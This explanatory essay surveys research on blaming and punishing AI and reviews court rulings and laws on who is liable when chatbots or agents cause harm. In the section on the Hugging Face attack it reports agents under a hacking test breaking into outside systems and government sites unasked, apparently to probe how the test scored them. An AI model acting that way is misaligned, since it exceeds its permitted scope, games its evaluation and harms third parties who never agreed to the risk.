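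Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the criminal means itself, with its blame rising from 47 to 74. But an AI that sought money to gain influence got no more blame than one that picked a criminal way to follow its instructions. Participants also blamed people more than the AI for the same conduct. A person who chose hacking got 94, compared with 74 for the AI, and a person who asked only for money got 50, compared with 26.

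Stuart and Kneer tested whether people judge the same harm differently depending on what kind of agent causes it. Their 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The kind of agent made almost no difference to how wrong participants thought the action was. Jarvis's knowledge made a large difference, explaining about a fifth of the variation left after allowing for the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.19). According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company.

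The evidence is mixed on whether people blame an AI more when its mind seems humanlike. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Minjoo Joo on real incidents, such as software that tagged photos in racist ways. In some versions, Joo gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. People who saw the AI's mind as more humanlike blamed it considerably more. But in *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, where an AI gave wrong medical advice, describing the AI in human rather than mechanical terms made no significant difference.

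People also blame machines that only give advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), robots that advised someone not to act in a moral dilemma received an average blame rating of 5.26, compared with 3.39 for human advisers, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. When the advice was to act, the gap was half as large and the evidence for it was inconclusive. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study of AI assistants that advise drivers. Participants insisted that the assistants were just tools, yet held them partly responsible for what the drivers did. They assigned the assistants more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, so they were not only looking for something to blame.

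### Punishment that people do not expect to work

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about offences in medicine or war. Each participant judged an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at 0.54 and the humans' at 1.92.

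Participants who judged a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), although a machine without assets can't pay a fine. They were more optimistic that the machine could learn from what it had done (0.55).

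Lima and colleagues suggest that the hope of reform may be crucial to people's wish to punish machines. Their figures count against this, because participants who expected a machine to reform were no keener to punish it (correlation −0.02), while those who expected deterrence or retribution were somewhat keener (0.34 and 0.28). The people who most wanted punishment were therefore less inconsistent than the averages suggest, though Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted some punishment whether or not it would work.

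*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra in which a computer program split a shared fund unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward to punish the computer by reducing its share, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap" between the punishment the law provides and what victims want. Punishing the developer might not close it, because people can't choose to be satisfied by seeing somebody else punished. But they say there is very little research on what the public expects. The wish to punish may depend on the setting. In *People May Punish, but Not Blame Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a robot in online videos showed some willingness to punish it. In a laboratory study, participants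 were unwilling to blame or punish the robot.

### What people may mean by blaming a machine

One explanation is that people are confused about what machines are. Stuart and Kneer asked whether the robot literally knew that it would pollute the groundwater or only "knew" it in quotation marks, and participants accepted that it literally knew. But knowing something is different from being able to suffer for it, and few people seem to think that machines can suffer.

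*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, an AI system deletes a business's data. In another, a scam uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The AI's share was almost unrelated to how far participants thought everyday AI systems could plan (a correlation of 0.12) or feel (0.11), and two-thirds gave such systems the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure. These results count against the idea that people blame AI because they think it has feelings, although participants rated the systems they use, not the one in the case.

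Blaming a machine could also be a way to send a message to its makers. Some participants in the interview study *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the programmer or developer, whom they saw as the cause of anything the technology did. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors gave an AI 35% of the fault for deleting files but added that it could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The jurors also blamed the AI much more often in the two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm.

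Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the fault people assign to an AI is really meant for its deployer. They told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. If the AI's share was meant for the deployer, participants should have moved it there. Three participants who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

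| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who ended with 55% for the deployer treated the AI's fault as the deployer's. The one who chose 47% scaled up everyone's share proportionally. The one who chose 30% gave the deployer less than before, although there were 15 extra points to distribute. Of the 97 answers that had blamed an AI, 71 raised the share of the victim, the user or both. In 26 answers, the rise was larger than proportional scaling would produce. The idea that people blame an AI to send a message to its makers is therefore plausible for some people but not for most.

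People may instead mean a thinner kind of blame than they direct at one another, like the attributability blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend. Some of the mock jurors said that the AI had shown a lack of care. In two studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that breaking a norm increased blame by similar amounts for humans and machines. This kind of blame doesn't require the machine to feel anything, which fits the weak correlations and explains why people blame AI systems while calling them tools. This account explains the blame ratings better than the other two do, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to punish a machine. Some people may want to show others that the act was wrong, as Lima and colleagues suggest. The players who gave up money to punish a computer may just have been angry.

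### Whether the makers get less blame

The answer depends partly on how researchers ask. If participants divide 100% of the blame, any share they give the machine reduces someone else's. Joo found that companies got less blame when participants divided it, but not when they rated each party separately. Juries that assign fault by percentage also divide a fixed total. Under comparative negligence, a common American rule that reduces a victim's compensation by her share of the fault, the juror who raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% would have cost her $15,000 on a loss of $100,000.

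Other studies in which people rated each party separately also suggest that people can blame a machine and its makers together. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, the AI's blame ratings hardly changed, the developer's were high, and the user's fell. Lima and colleagues found that when a machine was fully autonomous, people held parties such as its manufacturer more responsible, and only its supervisor less responsible.

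But companies may be able to reduce their share of the blame by how they describe a product. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that people held a company less responsible for an AI's mistakes when the wording presented the AI as an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could exploit this by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Users do not always shift blame away from the company. When participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) considered a language model that claimed false authority, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user.

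Delegating a decision can also shift responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. On seven-point scales, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.56 when the AI's part was small to 3.87 when it was large, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The AI's level of involvement explained 39% of the variation in the human's ratings and 72% in the AI's. This shift may be reasonable, since the human had less authority when the AI played a larger part. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a more worrying result, that people could evade punishment more by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to another person.

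### Vignettes and real disputes

Vignettes state as fact what the parties to a real case argue about. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew exactly who had given which instruction, but the customer whose part is late does not know whether the agent or a manager chose the cheaper courier. Readers of a vignette also know the outcome. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, notes that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame the victim.

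Ratings also have no consequences for anyone, and a few people change their answers when money is at stake. Nguyen and colleagues told some of their mock jurors that a victim who was at least 50% at fault would get nothing. One juror then lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation. Such changes were rare, but real jurors might make more of them after hearing an injured person testify. Court records can't show how often real jurors blame an AI, because jurors divide fault among the parties and an AI is never one of them.

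Dealing with a machine is also different from reading about one. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt. Many students became visibly upset and argued with the robot. On average, the students judged it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine. This result conflicts with the laboratory study by Lee and colleagues, so meeting a robot in person does not reliably make people more or less willing to blame it.

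Most of these studies record a single judgement by someone who is not involved in the dispute. A customer with a real complaint can ask the retailer why the part was late and change her mind when she hears the answer. She may also stop being angry once somebody apologises or pays her.

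## What courts, legislatures and companies have done when AI systems caused harm

Courts can order somebody to pay for a harm before people agree on who deserves the blame. When an AI system has misled people or broken into a computer, judges and officials have looked for a company or a person to hold responsible.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day Moffatt searched Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its message linked to a page where the airline's policy ruled out such requests after the trip. Moffatt booked flights both ways and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

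*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. Later accounts often attribute the quoted words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase. In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

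The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a separate entity. A ticket clerk is a separate legal person who can be responsible for her own actions, yet her employer is generally liable for what she tells passengers at work. Rivers therefore did not need to decide whether a machine can be responsible for anything.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it carelessly gave Moffatt misleading information and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The finding of carelessness rests on little evidence. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, observes that apparently nobody presented evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. Rivers did not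 have to name a careless employee to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 were damages and the rest interest and fees. (The fares listed in the decision actually give damages of 670.88, so two mistakes in addition seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.)

Moffatt won because the airline had misinformed a customer, not because it had broken a promise. The difference would matter to the customer in the courier case. If the offer of 1,000 dollars binds the retailer, she gets 1,000 dollars. If she claims instead that the retailer misinformed her about the delivery date, compensation would aim to put her where she would have been without the misleading message. She saved 80 dollars by not ordering from the local dealer and lost 2,000 dollars' worth of work, so she could ask for 1,920 dollars, assuming the dealer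 would have delivered on time. But she would have to prove carelessness, and a court might treat "by Friday" as an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* says that an organisation that makes a chatbot available can be liable to a customer who reasonably relied on its answer, even if the chatbot had no authority to waive a fee or change a contract. A chatbot that greets a customer by name inside her own account invites more reliance than one that looks up office hours.

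### Invented qualifications and a promise of 100,000 yuan

German judges have considered the defence of autonomy in more detail. In April 2025, a visitor to a beauty clinic's website asked its chatbot about two doctors known there as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot wrongly replied that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and in later answers gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued the clinic's company in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm and won in May 2026.

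The clinic's defence resembled Matthias's argument about learning machines. The clinic claimed that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical calculations, that nobody controlled its individual answers, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the mistake. The judges accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers. But the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could limit what it wrote, and the judges considered this enough control to make the answers the clinic's own conduct. As evidence, they noted that the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the complaint by adding an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist.

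The mistake was easy to repair, so the clinic could have prevented it once it knew where to look. The judges also reasoned that the clinic could have foreseen the mistake, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and a careful business would have realised that a chatbot might invent an answer. This is convincing for such a predictable question. It would be less convincing if the retailer's agent offered a customer 1,000 dollars unprompted and no such system had ever done anything similar. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

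The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay 260 euros for the association's warning letter. Each culpable repetition could bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros or, failing that, detention. The managing directors would serve the detention, since a company or a chatbot cannot be detained. Those directors are the two doctors, which may be why DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, although the judgment is against their company. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

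Later in May, a regional court in Munich reached a similar result about a search engine. It held the operator directly liable for AI-generated overviews that made false claims about companies (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content rather than as search results, so the operator could not use the protections that EU law gives to search engines and hosting services.

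In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the system insisted that it was right, offered 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in China's Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* reports that the court rejected the claim because AI lacks the capacity for civil rights and so cannot make legally recognised expressions of intent.

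That reason alone would not protect the developer, since a company can be bound by words that a machine prints. The court also had to deny that the promise was the developer's. As Gowling WLG, a law firm, summarises the ruling, AI-generated statements do not express the provider's intent, and an AI cannot act as the provider's agent or representative. The provider is liable only if it was at fault. Neither side appealed. (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) dates the judgment to 29 December 2025, and other reports date it to January 2026.)

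The tribunal in British Columbia and the court in Hangzhou both refused to treat an AI as a legal person, but the tribunal made Air Canada pay and the court did not make the developer pay. Refusing to hold an AI liable therefore doesn't settle whether the company is. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to Moffatt, who was about to buy a ticket, whereas Liang had asked a general question and had little reason to think that the developer meant to be bound by the AI's offer. The courier customer is closer to Moffatt, because the retailer was selling her the part. If the agent made up the 1,000 dollars, however, its offer also resembles the one to Liang, and she would need to show that the retailer had let the agent appear authorised to make it.

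### When the user directs the agent

An agent can also work for the customer. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge found that Perplexity had likely broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed on 4 August. It reasoned that the statute "contemplates access by a person" (Ballard Spahr, 2026) and concluded that Perplexity does not itself access Amazon's computers through its agent (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

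PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that whoever directs an agent to enter a password-protected site is responsible. That makes sense when a shopper tells an assistant to buy soap. But the interpretation may be too broad, because the decision concerned a preliminary order under one statute. It also doesn't establish who is responsible when an agent enters a computer that nobody told it to enter.

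### Electronic persons and an excluded excuse

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to examine several options for dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. This proposal never became law.

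More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. The following year, an expert group that advised the Commission concluded that new legal persons were unnecessary, because existing people and companies could generally be held responsible for the risks of even fully autonomous technology. The Parliament changed its position and based its 2020 proposals for a liability law on the premise that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

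In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue the people and companies behind an AI system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases it would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

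The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a customer who lost only a day of work.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In Hart's terms, the legislature removed one of the exceptions that can follow "unless". The retailer could no longer argue that its agent had acted by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

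The law does not guarantee that anyone will be liable. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims about AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk they pose to others. If an agent harms someone even though everyone took reasonable care, the victim has no negligence claim. Strict liability would give the victim a claim, but it would make careful companies pay as well as careless ones.

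Several American states have passed laws that rule out the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The laws also cover nature, because campaigners elsewhere had sought legal rights for rivers and forests. Utah's law bars government bodies from recognising legal personhood in an AI, a body of water, a plant or the weather. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would also have barred AI systems from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

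Other countries can reach the same position without a special statute. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) advises that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a contract, owe a customer a duty of care or be sued. Courts have to apply the ordinary law of contract, negligence and consumer protection to the businesses and people around it.

### Who answered for the Hugging Face attack

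The most serious test of these rules so far began in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that a group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

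OpenAI publicly described the attack as the most severe incident of its kind that it had identified from its models, as quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). It blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI's explanation describes the attack as something the models did. In the experiments on wording, people held a company less responsible when its AI was described as an agent. But OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, and officials have not accepted the agents' autonomy as an excuse. In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing OpenAI over the attack. PYMNTS notes that the company that suffers such a break-in pays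 for the cleanup. Hugging Face will therefore pay unless somebody reimburses it, although it never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

The agents' messages and reasoning served only as evidence for explaining the attack. Outside investigators from METR studied them and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly because they wanted to understand how the test scored them. If so, this is a useful account of why the attack happened. But it is closer to an eyewitness's report than to an answer in Kiener's sense, because the investigators inferred it from records and no agent had to justify itself to Hugging Face.

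Dickinson Wright also reports that agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and reports attempts to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government sites. An Australian patient whose records are on a government website has even less connection to OpenAI than Hugging Face had. She has no contract with the company and may never have used its products, so an attack exposes her to a risk she had no chance to refuse.

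On 1 October 2026, the American senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would expose companies that build or run AI agents to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something. The bill was still a proposal in November, when an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright described it. The article also says that one of the largest AI providers has, by contrast, introduced terms that make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

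Such terms can settle whether the provider or a customer that accepted them bears a loss, but they generally can't take away the claims of someone who never agreed to them. If the retailer had agreed to terms like these, it might be unable to recover its 1,000 dollars from the provider. Hugging Face would not lose a claim against a provider because of a contract it never signed.

### The case for making agents liable

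None of these measures would make an AI agent itself pay. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law will eventually need to do this, for reasons of deterrence. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents make many decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that can differ from those of their makers and users.
2. Because people cannot fully control their agents, penalties for people will not prevent all the harm that agents do.
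3. A competent agent will avoid a harmful act if the penalty would set back its goals more than the act would advance them.
4. So the law should also penalise agents directly.

The argument requires the penalty to reach the right agent, whether or not that agent is conscious or deserves punishment. *How to Count AIs* therefore distinguishes "thin identification", which connects an AI's action to a human or company behind it, from "thick identification", which picks out the agent itself as a stable thing with coherent goals.

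Thin identification can already be difficult. In May 2026, an attack forced the software registry RubyGems to temporarily stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages involved had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. A rule requiring every agent to carry a verifiable owner's name would help, but only with agents whose owners complied.

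Thick identification is harder because the usual ways of telling people apart don't work with AI agents. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical home assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved the decision.

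The assistant and its seventeen copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. They started with the same goal, so if a court had one copy deleted, the others could carry on as before, whereas a person sent to prison has no copies to do so.

Shared weights cause a different problem. Suppose the retailer's agent and a rival's agent run on the same language model, but the rival told its agent never to deliver late. If a regulator withdrew the model because of the retailer's late parts, it would also shut down the rival's more punctual agent. The hardware does not identify the agent either, because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

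An agent's goals also depend on its instructions and memory, which people can change in seconds. If the manager replaces "keep shipping costs low" with "never deliver late" on Saturday, the agent's goal changes even though its weights stay the same. A penalty on Monday would fall on a system that no longer has the goal that made the part late. People's goals change too, but they usually remember what they did, and they keep the same bank account.

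METR counted about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack, of which about 700 took part. Deterring such agents individually would require deciding whether the other 500 or so were blameless or parts of the same culprit. California sued OpenAI, so it did not have to decide this.

### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes letting AI agents run registered companies, called A-corps, to avoid having to count the agents themselves. Each company would have human owners and its own property. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate, and nobody could make a contract or spend money on the company's behalf without it. The manager could grant more limited permissions to other AIs.

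Anyone could trace a certified act to the company's owners, which solves thin identification. Thick identification would emerge more gradually. Agents need money and computing power for almost any long-term goal, so a manager would have a reason to share control only with agents that shared its goals. A manager that chose badly would let others waste the company's resources, and the company would eventually fail. The companies that survived would behave like unified agents and try to avoid fines, whatever was happening among the AIs inside them.

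This is a clever solution, because courts already know how to count companies. It also conflicts less with laws like Utah's than one might expect, since the legal person would be the company and not the AI. Other laws would have to change, such as Delaware's requirement that a company's directors be human.

But an agent needs a certificate only for acts that require legal authority, such as signing a lease. It could still break into a computer without one. The proposal would therefore make contracts easier to trace than attacks, unless network and computing providers refused to serve agents without certificates.

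The incentives also depend on agents having plans for the future. If an agent's only goal is to win a test that ends on Friday, a fine the following Monday won't deter it. And even if the most careful companies survive, the people harmed by badly run companies that go bankrupt may go unpaid, as with any defendant that lacks the money to pay a judgment.

### Separating the duties from the rights

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that an AI could be a legal person without having all the rights and duties of a human being. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, owed both by and to the person, which a society can assign separately. Property already works this way, since someone may have a right to use land but not to sell it. A legislature could similarly allow courts to penalise an AI without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

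The paper gives two precedents. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can have the ship arrested, then sold if nobody pays. The ship's legal status consists of liabilities. By contrast, the Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017 in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people, and its status mainly creates duties to look after it.

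An AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies. If it then harmed somebody, no living owner could answer for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that a court could treat the AI like a ship and seize its funds or "arrest" its software. The AI would also need what the paper calls an address, a stable identity through which people could find it and hold it to its obligations.

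The comparison is strongest for the funds. A shipowner will often pay to get a ship back because it is valuable and hard to duplicate. Software is easy to copy, and an AI with no owner has nobody to pay for its release. If a copy kept running elsewhere, the court would have seized very little. The need for an address also brings back the problem of thick identification, although a wallet with money in it might be a good enough address for someone who only wants compensation.

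Any version of AI personhood faces the objection that makers and users could avoid liability by shifting it to an agent that has no money to pay damages. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, it should still be liable when it replaces the writer with software.

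This is a strong objection to making an agent liable *instead of* its maker, but an agent could be liable as well as its maker. When a delivery driver runs someone over, the victim can often sue both the driver and his employer. A legislature could likewise let the courier customer collect from the agent's wallet first and from the retailer for the rest. The objection applies more strongly to A-corps, because their owners would have limited liability. The owners could still be liable for harms they could reasonably have prevented, but customers would bear more of the losses from other harms.

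The objection is weaker for the ownerless AI, since there may be no one left to escape liability. But the argument for personhood is also limited, because most AI agents, including the retailer's, have an owner whom a customer can find, and a legislature could require every agent to have one.

### Liability without a moral verdict

The judges in the chatbot cases needed a defendant that the law recognised and a rule connecting that defendant to the harm. They did not have to decide whether a machine understood its words or deserved resentment. The Hamm court could order the clinic to stop without finding anyone morally at fault. Rivers did find that Air Canada had been careless, but judged this by what a reasonable company would do, without examining any individual's conscience.

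If a legislature made an AI agent's wallet liable for late deliveries, a judgment against the wallet would not be evidence that the agent has moral agency, just as arresting a ship to secure a legal claim is not evidence that the ship has it.

Explaining a harm is also separate from paying for it. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada was not ordered to pay him until February 2024.
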